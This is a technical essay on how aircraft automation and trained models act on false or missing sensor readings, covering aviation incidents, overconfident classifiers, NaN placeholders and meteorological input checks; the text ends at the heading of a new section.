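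Frozen vanes can also set off the protection when the aircraft is flying normally. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing out of Bilbao. According to an interim report by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), vane 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees about eight minutes after take-off, and vane 2 stuck at 4.6 degrees a minute later. Both values were ordinary for a climb and did no harm at first.

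The stall protection activates when the angle exceeds a limit, which falls as the aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, the limit fell to 4.2 degrees. The computers were using an angle of 4.5 degrees, which was now over the limit even though no reading had changed. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. He pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the descent still reached 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, roughly 4,000 feet below where the dive had begun.

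The third vane was working throughout. The computers compare all three vanes to test for disagreement but calculate with only vanes 1 and 2 unless one of those fails the test. About a minute after the nose-down command began, the third vane differed from the other two by more than the threshold, and the computers rejected its data. The rejection therefore did not cause the dive, but it led to a fault message naming the third vane, and the crew switched off the wrong air data unit. Nothing changed, so they switched it back on.

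Technicians on the ground had received all three readings in an automatic message and suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 08:59, 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off the second unit. Because the computers had already rejected the third unit, they then changed to a simpler control mode without this stall protection. Until then, a pilot had needed to hold the stick back constantly to keep the aircraft level.

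A test for stuck values might have flagged the two vanes much earlier, since neither had moved for about six minutes before the dive. Such a test could also flag a healthy vane, which may move very little in smooth air. Airbus attributed the stuck vanes to freezing, but an examination of all three sensors found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain a blockage. The BFU was still working out how likely such an event was.

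When Airbus developed the A330 and A340, it recognised that the algorithm would reject the correct vane if the other two deviated by similar amounts. It judged a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable", the ATSB reports. But cold air and rinsing water can reach several vanes at once. The XL Airways and Lufthansa aircraft belonged to the A320 family, so they don't directly test Airbus's estimate for the A330. Still, after the Lufthansa flight, Airbus sent similar emergency instructions to A330 and A340 operators.

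Maintenance can also make two sensors wrong at the same time. On 12 July 2024, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 belonging to the Russian airline Gazpromavia crashed on a short flight home from a repair facility, killing the three crew members. BAAA's *Crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100-95LR near Apraksino* reports that the investigators, who finished their work in July 2025, found that someone had mixed up the covers of the left and right angle-of-attack sensors during maintenance. As a result, both primary air data systems received readings that were too high, and the value the computers derived from them triggered the stall protection. The crew, unsure why the aircraft was not responding as expected, then exceeded the speed limit, which activated the overspeed protection as well. The summary attributes the crash to the two protections operating simultaneously.

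Comparing the two systems would have revealed little, but both were inconsistent with other data on board. Just before the first descent, the aircraft was flying almost level with its nose 5 to 6 degrees above the horizon, while the recorded angle of attack was 10 to 11 degrees, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee's running account of its investigation, *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024). In steady level flight, the two angles should be about the same. Checking the angle of attack against the aircraft's pitch could therefore have exposed an error of about 5 degrees, provided the check allowed for climbs, descents and gusts.

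### Air France flight 447

A check can also correctly reject bad data and still leave an aircraft in danger. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and their readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected with good reason, because it depended on a speed the aircraft could no longer measure reliably. The fallback was to hand control to the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude without a reliable airspeed reading. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled.

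The stall warning depends on the angle of attack. The software treated the angle as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and it gave no warning without a valid angle. This rule makes sense on the ground, where the air may be too slow to align the vane that measures the angle. But in flight, the stall became so deep that the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilots lowered the nose, as they should to recover from a stall, the measured airspeed rose, the software treated the angle as valid again and the warning came back.

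A crew that trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. Nobody can know how much this influenced the pilots, who had many other confusing signals to deal with. The fallback was still flawed, because silence could mean either that there was no stall or that the software had no usable data. A separate message for missing data would have distinguished the two.

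Breaking Defense, an American defence news site, wrote of the crash that the automation "worked exactly as designed" but perhaps should have been designed differently. Both rejections followed their rules, but neither rule provided a safe way to continue.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

Data can also go wrong after a sensor has measured it correctly. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. Twenty-two people received minor injuries, according to the official narrative reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). According to BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the nose-down movement lasted 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably occurred while control was switching between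 flight computers. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes JetBlue as telling the US regulator that its technical staff had identified one of the flight computers as the cause and replaced it.

A month later, Airbus told airlines to change the software or hardware on many A320-family aircraft before their next scheduled flight, saying that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. For about two-thirds of the affected aircraft, the fix was to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which took about two hours, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*. Thales, which made the computer, replied that its hardware met Airbus's specification and that it was not responsible for the software.

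The evidence for a cause is weaker here than in the older cases. The US National Transportation Safety Board has issued a factual report that does not give a probable cause, so the radiation explanation rests mainly on Airbus's analysis. If Airbus is right, checking the sensor readings as they arrived would not have helped, because the corruption happened later. Qantas 72 is a better-established case of corruption inside a computer, since the fault was in an air data unit and not in a vane. At Airbus's request, the manufacturer improved the unit's ability to detect errors in the data it transmits.

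### Design errors or a permanent gap

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* argues against seeing these accidents as ordinary design errors with known cures, a view some people hold because engineers could name a specific remedy after most of them. Dekker and Woods object that manufacturers repair each case separately and leave the general risk in place. They argue that no engineering can fully close the gap between a system's model and the world, so designers must also plan for when a powerful system acts on a wrong model.

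The paper recommends designing automation for supervision from the beginning. The people in charge must be able to see what the automation is doing and why, and to stop or redirect it quickly. The paper also recommends that manufacturers treat misbehaviour by powerful automation as a top-level failure in their risk analyses and tests, instead of assuming that a component is safe if it follows its specification.

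The Qantas 72 accident supports the engineers' remedy. Once the first dive started, the control sticks had no effect for 1.8 seconds, so no supervisor could have stopped it in that time, and the new algorithm protects every crew from the same pattern of spikes. But the faulty unit had been sending wrong values for two minutes before the dive, so a crew that knew which unit was at fault and how to isolate it might have had time to act. In December 2008, the same kind of unit developed a fault on another Qantas A330. Its crew followed a procedure that Airbus had issued after the accident and returned safely to Perth. This outcome is encouraging, but most faults of this kind would not have caused a dive anyway, because the spikes also had to come 1.2 seconds apart.

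The flights with two wrong vanes give more support to Dekker and Woods. The Lufthansa crew had enough control to save the aircraft but little help in finding out what was wrong. The fault message named the working vane, and the crew's handbook had no procedure for the situation. Airbus then introduced a procedure for switching off two of the three air data units, which gave pilots a way to redirect the automation. It called this provisional and was also working on a permanent solution. BAAA's summary of the Superjet crash lists the lack of guidance for crews among the causes. The manufacturer has since added such guidance and told operators to follow the maintenance manual strictly. The XL Airways crew did not know that their vanes had frozen, so they had no reason to stop relying on the protection they were testing.

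Air France 447 is a difficult case for both sides. A better stall warning, the obvious engineering fix, would not have given the autopilot the aircraft's speed. The design's fallback was human supervision, which failed. Dekker and Woods can reply that they object to just this kind of sudden handover with misleading signals, and they acknowledge that moving from monitoring to active control in an abnormal situation is hard. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, similarly told Breaking Defense that it is unreasonable to expect a person to do nothing 99 percent of the time and "then leap in". A bad handover can also distort judgements of who was at fault. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for people who take the blame for automated systems over which they had little control.

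If Airbus's explanation is right, the JetBlue incident supports the engineers' view. The dive lasted only a few seconds and the autopilot ended it, so a better display for the pilots would have made little difference, but a software change might prevent another such dive.

Dekker and Woods are probably right that some gap will always remain. Airbus's engineers had built several layers of checks into the A330 and had foreseen the problem of two wrong vanes, yet failures of both kinds still occurred on passenger flights. But this doesn't show that supervision is the best protection in every case. The paper examines only the two MAX crashes in detail and leaves how to build good supervision to other work, so it doesn't estimate how often supervision would succeed. The engineers have a better record, with one dive from this gap in 28 million flight hours, but that figure covers a single weakness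 in two related aircraft types.

How much a supervisor can do depends heavily on the time available. The Lufthansa crew had nearly an hour and outside help, while the Qantas crew had less than two seconds. If harm can come faster than a person can react, it is safer to limit how far the automation can move the controls, as Boeing did in the redesigned MCAS. On Qantas 72, a lower limit would have made the dive gentler whatever the cause of the false angle. It would also have weakened the protection in a real stall, so the right limit depends on how often false angles and real stalls occur.

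## Why a trained model gives an answer to any input

Trained models can act on a false reading just as the hand-written flight software in these accidents did. A neural network, the most common kind today, multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds constants, applies a simple function to each result, and repeats this over several layers. These operations work on any number, so the network gives an answer whether a reading is true or false, unless a designer adds a way to withhold one.

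### Training leaves most inputs open

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over N examples:

average error = (1/N) × Σ error(model's answer to example i, correct answer to example i)

An input unlike any training example does not affect the average error that training minimizes. Suppose a model learns from temperatures between 10 and 90 °C. Two versions of it that agree throughout that range but differ at 850 °C have the same average error, so the data give no reason to prefer either. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) describes a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images. If a pixel is brighter than any in the training data, the controller may output an extreme voltage.

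A network's behavior outside its training data depends largely on its design. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If such a network has a single input variable, the graph of its output is a chain of straight segments. Training places the bends where the data curve, and beyond the last bend the final segment continues forever.

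In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. All of them fitted that range almost exactly. Outside it, a ReLU network roughly follows the line 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36. A network built with the sigmoid function, which flattens at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The training data were the same, so the difference came from the choice of activation function. Rocha and colleagues write that the network "does not fail to answer" outside the training range, because it performs the same operation there as on familiar inputs.

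Testing the model on examples held back from training doesn't solve this if they come from the same range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on what such tests can establish. Suppose two candidate laws differ by a typical amount ε inside the training range, and there are n measurements with random errors of size σ. For at least one of the two laws, any method of choosing between them will be right with a probability of at most

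Φ(√n × ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is 0.01, σ is 1 and n is 100, the limit is Φ(0.05), or 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. With a million measurements the limit is close to 100%, so more data can help if the laws differ at all inside the range. If they agree exactly there, the limit stays at 50% however much data there is.

In practice, even a network trained on perfect measurements may give wrong answers outside its training range. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on noise-free values of sin(x) between −π and π. Its error was 0.3% in that range and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges, because those inputs repeat every 2π, as the sine wave does. TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on other data, continued the sine wave with an error of about 9%.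 But it also forecast a sine wave when its data came from a polynomial that resembles one only in the training range. Its earlier training had supplied an assumption that was correct only for the real sine wave.

### A classifier's probabilities must add up to one

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes and gives each a probability. Consider a detector that estimates whether a machine is overheating from its temperature T in degrees Celsius. It first calculates the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of overheating divided by the probability of not overheating:

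z = 0.4(T − 80)

It then converts z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). At 80 degrees, z is 0 and p is 50%. At 85 degrees, z is 2 and p is 88%, which is sensibly cautious for a reading near the boundary. If a broken sensor sends 850, z is 308. The calculated chance that the machine is not overheating is about 1 in 10^134, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds p to exactly 100%.

The formula treats distance from the boundary as strength of evidence. That works between 70 and 90 degrees, where a hotter reading makes overheating more likely. At 850 degrees, a person would conclude that something was wrong with the sensor, but the detector has only two classes, and neither covers a broken sensor.

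With more than two classes, probabilities are usually calculated with the softmax formula. The network computes a score f_k for each class k, and the probability of that class is e^(f_k) divided by the sum of e^f over all the classes. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that ReLU classifiers behave much like the overheating detector. As almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the probability of one class approaches 100%. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within any of the regions described below, a condition that almost any normally trained network should meet.

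The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.
2. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many, a line running outwards from the origin must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
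3. In that last region each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class with the fastest-growing score pulls ahead of the others without limit, and the softmax formula turns the growing lead into a probability approaching 100%.

For example, suppose the scores of two classes in the last region are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. They are equal at α = 5. At α = 50 the first class leads by 9, which gives it a probability of 99.99%, even though the input has not become more typical of that class.

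The theorem matters for safety because a common precaution is to act only when the classifier's confidence is high and to ask a person otherwise. These networks are most confident far from the training data, where their confidence is least informative. Hein and colleagues also point out that rescaling the probabilities afterwards does not help. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to give a separate warning that an input is unlike the training data.

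Strictly, the theorem applies only to inputs without an upper limit, but pixel values run from 0 to 1. To find out how large the values had to be, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The typical multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on photographs. When they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, over 98% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. Clipping an extreme value to the nearest permitted one therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a high-confidence answer.

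When a ten-class photograph classifier was also trained to give low confidence on noise images, its average confidence on similar noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, which is an even spread over the ten classes. Larger multipliers could still raise it to 99.9%. A radial basis function network avoids the problem by design, because its scores depend on the distance to the training examples and approach zero far away, making its probabilities nearly equal. But it still outputs probabilities for the known classes, so another part of the system has to treat an even spread as a reason not to act.

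### Software turns absence into a number

Sometimes no reading arrives. A network needs a number for each of its inputs, so programmers usually substitute a value before the model runs. Suppose the reading is missing when the machine is at 95 °C, a temperature at which the detector would give a 99.8% probability of overheating. The table shows what the same detector calculates from four common substitutes, with invented values for the last two.

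| Substitute | Temperature used | Log-odds | Probability of overheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −32 | About 1 in 80 trillion |
| Error code | −999 | −431.6 | Effectively zero |
| Last known value | 60 | −8 | 0.03% |
| Average of the training data | 50 | −12 | 0.0006% |

All four hide the fault. The error code is the easiest for a check to spot, because no machine is at −999 °C. The last known value and the average look ordinary, so nobody can tell them from real measurements. Substituting the last value may be reasonable for a few seconds if the machine heats slowly, but the program needs to record that the value is a substitute and how old it is. A designer can also give the model a second input that is 1 when the reading is missing and 0 otherwise. The model can learn to use this marker only if some readings were also missing in its training data, preferably for the same reasons.

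Placeholders can spread into the training data too. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that errors in input data can cancel out any gain in a model's speed or accuracy. Their leading example, summarised in ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, is an outage at Google involving a model that learned each day from the previous day's queries. A request for one piece of data began to fail for some queries and returned the error code −1. Since −1 was also a legitimate value for that input, the data looked normal. The model used the false values to answer queries, and they later entered its training data. From then on, retraining would fit the model to the error, and comparing new data with recent data would detect less and less of the problem.

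Another common marker is NaN, short for "not a number", which computers produce for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. It looks safer than −999 because nobody could mistake it for a temperature, but it can disable a safety rule without any error message. Consider this one:

if temperature > 90, shut down

The international standard for computer arithmetic defines NaN as neither less than, equal to, nor greater than any number. In most programming languages, a comparison can return only true or false, not "unknown", so NaN > 90 is false and the machine keeps running. NaN < 90 is also false, as is a test of whether NaN equals itself, and only a "not equal" test returns true.

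The wording of a check therefore matters. "Reject the reading if it is below 5 or above 275" lets NaN through, because both comparisons are false. "Accept the reading only if it is at least 5 and at most 275" rejects it. The two rules give the same result for every real number, so testing with ordinary temperatures would not reveal the difference.

A NaN contributed to a racing accident in 2020. The Acronis SIT Autonomous team's driverless car left the starting line at the Thruxton circuit in Britain, turned hard right and hit the pit wall. According to Hackaday's *Fail Of The Week* (2020), one of the car's modules had sent out a NaN during initialisation, while a human driver was at the controls. CarAdvice's *Roborace autonomous car slams into pit-wall before reaching first corner* quotes a person claiming to be a team mechanic, who wrote that the steering signal became NaN and the steering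 then locked fully to the right. The operators could see the value, but it was among some 1,500 others. An engineer explained in The Drive's *why that autonomous race car crashed straight into a wall* that they normally watched only the indicator flags, which were all green.

A missing value can easily become an extreme command. Many controllers limit a command with a rule such as "if it is below the maximum, use it; otherwise use the maximum". If the missing value is stored as NaN ("not a number"), the comparison is false, so the rule selects the maximum. In a classifier, a NaN usually spreads through the network's sums until every class score is NaN. If a program then uses NumPy, a common Python library, to find the class with the highest score, it gets the first class on the list.

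*Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) lists 28 factors behind failures of AI systems, including not stopping immediately on an error condition. Placeholders make a program more likely to keep running in such cases because they remove the error that would have stopped it.

### A model without a fault hypothesis

Even when a model does receive a number, it usually can't represent the possibility that the number is false. An example from Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier knowledge with new evidence, shows this omission. Suppose we expect from experience that a room is at 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and we know that a working sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree, but the sensor reads −40 °C.

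The standard calculation weights each source by one over its squared standard deviation. The earlier knowledge gets a weight of 1/4 and the reading a weight of 1, so their shares are 20% and 80%:

estimate = 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−40) = −28 °C

The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.9 degrees, the same as for a reading of 20, so the calculation gives a probability close to 1 that the room is colder than most freezers. Each step is correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that a reading 60 degrees from the expected value is still the true temperature plus a small error. A linear model trained on many readings from working sensors would learn the same rule, 4 + 0.8 × reading, and would also give −28.

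Now suppose that the sensor has a 1% chance of being broken, and that a broken sensor is equally likely to send any value from −50 to 50, whatever the temperature. Each degree in that range then has a probability of 1/100. For a healthy sensor, readings should centre on 20 with a variance of 2² + 1² = 5. Bayes' rule compares how well the two hypotheses predict the reading r:

P(fault | r) = 0.01 × 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × h(r))

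Here h(r) is the normal density with mean 20 and variance 5. At r = −40 it is smaller than 10^−156, so a fault is practically certain. The reading then carries no information, so the estimate returns to 20.

| Reading | Estimate without a fault hypothesis | Probability of a fault | Estimate with a fault hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −28 | Almost 100% | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 93% | 19.4 |
| 12 | 13.6 | 25% | 15.2 |
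| 15 | 16 | 0.7% | 16.0 |
| 41 | 36.8 | Almost 100% | 20 |

The fault hypothesis helps little when a faulty reading looks ordinary. If the sensor breaks and sends 15 while the room is at 20, the calculated probability of a fault is about 0.7%, down from 1% before the reading, because a healthy sensor produces values near 15 somewhat more often than a broken one does. The estimate is 4 degrees too low, the same as without the hypothesis.

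The last row shows the opposite error. If the bedroom really is at 41 °C in a heatwave, the calculation attributes the reading to a sensor fault and estimates the temperature at 20 °C. Its ability to identify faults depends on the rest of the model, which here treats a very hot room as practically impossible. A broader range of expected temperatures would correct this, but the model would then accept more false readings.

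A trained model could learn a similar calculation from examples of broken sensors paired with the true temperatures. If all its examples come from working sensors, training rewards it for relying on every reading.

### Networks that drift towards the average

Not every network's predictions become more extreme on strange inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) used eight datasets to study networks whose inputs contain many values, such as images and text. The more easily a separate program could distinguish the new data from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions usually came to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for a model that predicts a number, it is typically the average of the training values.

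Training tunes each layer's weights to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the layers' constants, which do not depend on the input, increasingly determine the result. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

This result limits how far the theorem about ReLU networks generalises. But the drift makes a system safer only if the average answer is safe. Suppose 3% of the examples used to train an overheating detector show overheating. On strange inputs, its output would drift towards a 3% probability of overheating, and an operator would take that to mean the machine was healthy.

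Kang and colleagues showed that whether a model abstains on strange images depends heavily on what it learns to predict. In their test, a correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, however strange the images became, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data. Another network learned to predict the points for each choice. With ten classes, a blind guess is right one time in ten, so it earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. As the images became noisier, the network's predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained more often.

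There were exceptions. Images altered by an attacker produced predictions further from the average. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave ages closer to the average when the photographs were blurred, but higher ages when they contained impulse noise, in which scattered pixels take false values. The researchers suspect that the network treated the rough texture as wrinkles. This exception matters here because a failing camera might produce scattered false pixels.

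Rocha and colleagues argue that both patterns occur, divergence typically in networks with few inputs and an unlimited numerical output, and drift typically in networks with many inputs. They also attribute drift to normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard spread. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking signals in small networks with and without it. Rocha and colleagues consider drift more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

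Layer normalisation, a common kind of normalisation, keeps a network's outputs from growing without limit. Ziomek and colleagues proved this for idealised networks of infinite width. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the average output, taken over random starting weights, within a fixed bound. Small real networks behaved the same way in their experiments. They describe the bound as a certificate of safety for critical tasks, but this overstates the result, because a bounded output can still be badly wrong. For example, a steering command at full lock is within bounds even when the car should go straight.

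Some networks even give correct answers well outside their training data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) points to a growing body of work in scientific computing in which trained networks generalise much further than the pessimistic guarantees imply. This helps with unfamiliar inputs only if they are valid. If a broken sensor reads 850 °C, a model that extrapolated perfectly would give the right answer for a machine at 850 °C, but the actual machine is at some other temperature.

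### What people know about instruments

A model may apply its learned rules to new kinds of data that need additional rules, according to *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software that contains trained models. For instance, an obstacle detector for trains may recognise adults on the track but miss children if none appeared in its training data. People often handle such cases better, according to the chapter, because they use common sense and have some idea of which causes are plausible.

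Chanda and Banerjee give an early example from language models. When GPT-3, released in 2020, was asked how many eyes a foot has, it answered two. The question had the same form as one about a giraffe, which GPT-3 answered correctly, and recognizing that it made no sense required knowledge about feet. The example is too old to be strong evidence about current models, though vision-language models have a related failure, the mirage, in which they answer confidently about an image they never received.

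With sensors, it helps to know how instruments fail. A technician may know that a cut wire sends the reading to the end of its range, that a reading of exactly zero often comes from the software, or that a certain model of sensor sticks after rain. The technicians who told the Lufthansa crew that two vanes might have frozen were reasoning this way.

The Bayesian example shows how much this can help. Suppose a technician knows that half of all failures of this sensor leave it stuck between 14.5 and 15.5 °C, while the other half still give any value from −50 to 50. After a single reading of 15, the probability of a fault is now 26% instead of 0.7%, even though only the description of what a failure looks like has changed, not the reading or the failure rate. At 26%, it would be worth checking the sensor with a second thermometer.

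Designers can put this knowledge into software, but only for failures that somebody has recorded or imagined. The Roborace team had never seen its module send a NaN in testing.

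## What input checks can and cannot detect

Most input checks specify how valid readings behave and reject everything else, so they can catch faults that nobody has recorded or imagined. For example, a rule that accepted only numbers between full left and full right as steering commands would have rejected the Roborace car's NaN. But many false readings behave exactly like valid ones, and these checks miss them.

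### Checks on a single sensor

The simplest checks need one sensor and a few lines of code. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS, 2020) publishes such checks for temperature and salinity sensors at sea, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Guide to the Global Observing System* (WMO, 2017) does the same for automatic weather stations. The limits in the table are examples from these two documents, and operators can adjust them to the site.

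| Check | Rule | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Sea temperature must be between −2.5 and 40 °C (IOOS) | Broken wires, error codes, extreme spikes | Any false value inside the range |
| Rate of change | Air temperature must not change by more than 10 °C in a minute; more than 3 °C is suspect (WMO) | Spikes and sudden jumps | Constant offsets, slow drift, stuck values |
| Stuck value | Five readings in a row must not agree to within 0.05 degrees (IOOS) | Blocked sensors, repeated values | False values that fluctuate |
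| Age of data | The latest reading must be less than an hour old (IOOS) | Dropouts and stale readings | Stuck values with new time stamps |

The wider the range, the fewer errors a range check catches. Suppose a replacement sensor at sea sends Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Water at 15 °C arrives as 59 and fails the check, but water at 2 °C arrives as 35.6 and passes. IOOS therefore also requires a seasonal range, for example 12 to 18 °C in spring. A reading outside the seasonal range counts only as suspect, because real water temperatures sometimes fall outside it.

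The difficulty with a rate-of-change check is deciding what to compare the next reading with after a rejection. Suppose a thermometer at 20 °C breaks and sends 35 from then on. For raw sensor samples, WMO compares each value with the one before it, even if that one was suspect. The first 35 fails, but the second matches the first and passes. Comparing each value with the last accepted one would instead reject every later 35. But if the jump was real, this rule would reject a working sensor's readings until the temperature returned to 20. IOOS leaves the choice to operators and points out that a failed test doesn't show which of the two readings is bad.

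IOOS has a separate test for spikes, which compares a reading with the average of its two neighbours. The reading fails if the difference is more than 8 °C and is suspect if it is more than 3 °C. In the series 20, 30, 20, the middle reading is 10 degrees above the average of its neighbours and fails. If the spike lasts for two readings, as in 20, 30, 30, 20, each 30 is only 5 degrees above the average of its neighbours, so both are suspect but neither fails. The test also cannot check a reading until the next one arrives, which may be too late for a controller that acts at once.

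Working sensors sometimes report the same value repeatedly. WMO expects air temperature to vary by at least 0.1 °C in an hour but sets no minimum for soil temperature, which can be very stable. It also makes an exception for the ground surface near 0 °C, because melting snow holds it at the freezing point. Poor resolution can cause false alarms too. For example, a thermometer that reports whole degrees in a steady room would fail a five-reading test all day. Conversely, a blocked sensor can pass the test if its readings still fluctuate slightly, for instance because debris is wrapped around the sensor head. For that case IOOS suggests a 12-hour test that fails a sensor whose readings vary by less than 0.1 °C.

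The permitted age of a reading should depend on how quickly the quantity can change:

maximum age = tolerable error / fastest rate of change

If a room warms or cools by at most 2 degrees an hour and the thermostat can tolerate an error of half a degree, a reading is usable for 15 minutes. The timestamp has to record when the sensor took the measurement. If a network relay puts its own time on every message it forwards, an old reading will look fresh.

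### Agreement between sensors

Comparing different quantities can expose a value that looks normal on its own. The dew point, the temperature at which air becomes saturated with water, cannot be higher than the air temperature. A dew point of 14 °C would pass a range check, but it is inconsistent with an air temperature of 9 °C. WMO also treats rain from a cloudless sky as suspect, and flags both readings because the rule doesn't show which is wrong. *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, applies the idea to cars. A stop sign is unlikely on a highway where the last sign showed a speed limit of 120, so the car shouldn't brake for it. That rule would also make the car ignore a real stop sign that police had put up after an accident.

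If two sensors measure the same quantity, a check can compare their readings, but the limit on the difference must allow for noise in both. If each sensor has independent random errors with a standard deviation of σ, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. A limit of three standard deviations is then about 4.2σ, so an offset of 2σ in one sensor will usually pass.

IOOS describes the ideal second sensor as one that uses a different technology, sits beside the first and is serviced at a different time. Separate servicing guards against mistakes like the mixed-up covers on the Superjet. This arrangement is often too expensive, and more distant sensors are a poor substitute. In the sea, readings taken a few hundred metres apart horizontally, or less than 10 metres apart vertically, can differ greatly.

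With three sensors, taking the middle value protects against one faulty sensor, however large its error. The middle value is either a healthy reading or a faulty one that lies between two healthy readings, and is therefore close to correct. This isn't guaranteed if two sensors are broken, although the middle value is still a healthy reading if they err in opposite directions. For example, if the healthy sensor reads 20 and the broken ones read 5 and 35, the middle value is still 20.

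How much a majority vote among sensors helps depends on why they fail. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that affects every sensor, like the water that froze several vanes on XL Airways flight 888T. This adds a risk of 10 in a million, more than three times the independent risk. Using five sensors would reduce the independent risk to about 1 in 100 million, but the risk from shared causes would still be 10 in a million.

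### Comparing a reading with a physical model

A physical model can predict what a sensor should read. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the residual:

r = measured value − predicted value

Both the sensor and the model have errors, so a residual of 3 degrees may be alarming in one system and trivial in another. The normalised test divides the residual by its expected size and rejects the reading if the result exceeds a limit K, usually 3 or 4:

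|r| / σ_r > K, where σ_r = √(σ_sensor² + σ_model²)

Suppose a thermostat's model predicts that half an hour of heating will warm the room by 3 degrees, with σ_r = 0.5. If the sensor has stuck at 5 °C, the reading has not changed, so the residual is −3 and the normalised residual has magnitude 6. A range check would have accepted 5 °C indefinitely. But an open window or a failed heater could produce the same residual, because the test shows only that the measurement and the model disagree. This ambiguity was a problem for Schiaparelli's designers, who assumed that any disagreement with the radar was due to a radar error.

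WMO describes a version that predicts a station's value from four to eight surrounding weather stations. It recommends a limit of K = 4 and suggests that a smaller one may be better. About one correct value in 16,000 would exceed K = 4 even if the errors followed a normal distribution, so WMO is wrong to say that this limit never flags a correct value. A faulty neighbour can distort the prediction and make a working station look wrong, so WMO advises checking the neighbours first. The method does not work if several neighbours are wrong.

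A weather forecast can also supply the prediction. According to NORDKLIM, a Nordic programme on climate data, the Swedish weather service compares observations with a forecast made about six hours earlier. The comparison detects about 90% of errors but also increases the risk of discarding data. That risk is probably greatest in unusual weather, when forecasts are least reliable and correct observations are most valuable.

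Some physical models can identify the faulty value as well as detect it. Weather balloons report the height and temperature at which the air reaches certain pressures. Warm air takes up more space than cold air, so the temperatures t at the bottom and top of a layer largely determine its thickness:

thickness = A + B × (t_bottom + t_top)

WMO gives A as 1,300 metres and B as 2.38 metres per degree for the layer between 1,000 and 850 hectopascals (a unit of air pressure). For the next layer up, from 850 to 700 hectopascals, the values are 1,553 and 2.84. Suppose a transmission error adds 100 metres to the reported height of the 850 level. The lower layer appears 100 metres too thick and the upper one 100 metres too thin. If the error instead adds 20 degrees to the temperature at that level, both layers appear too thin, by 48 and 57 metres. All four discrepancies exceed the 30 metres that WMO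 tolerates, and their signs show whether the height or the temperature is wrong.

### Other measurements in place of a second sensor

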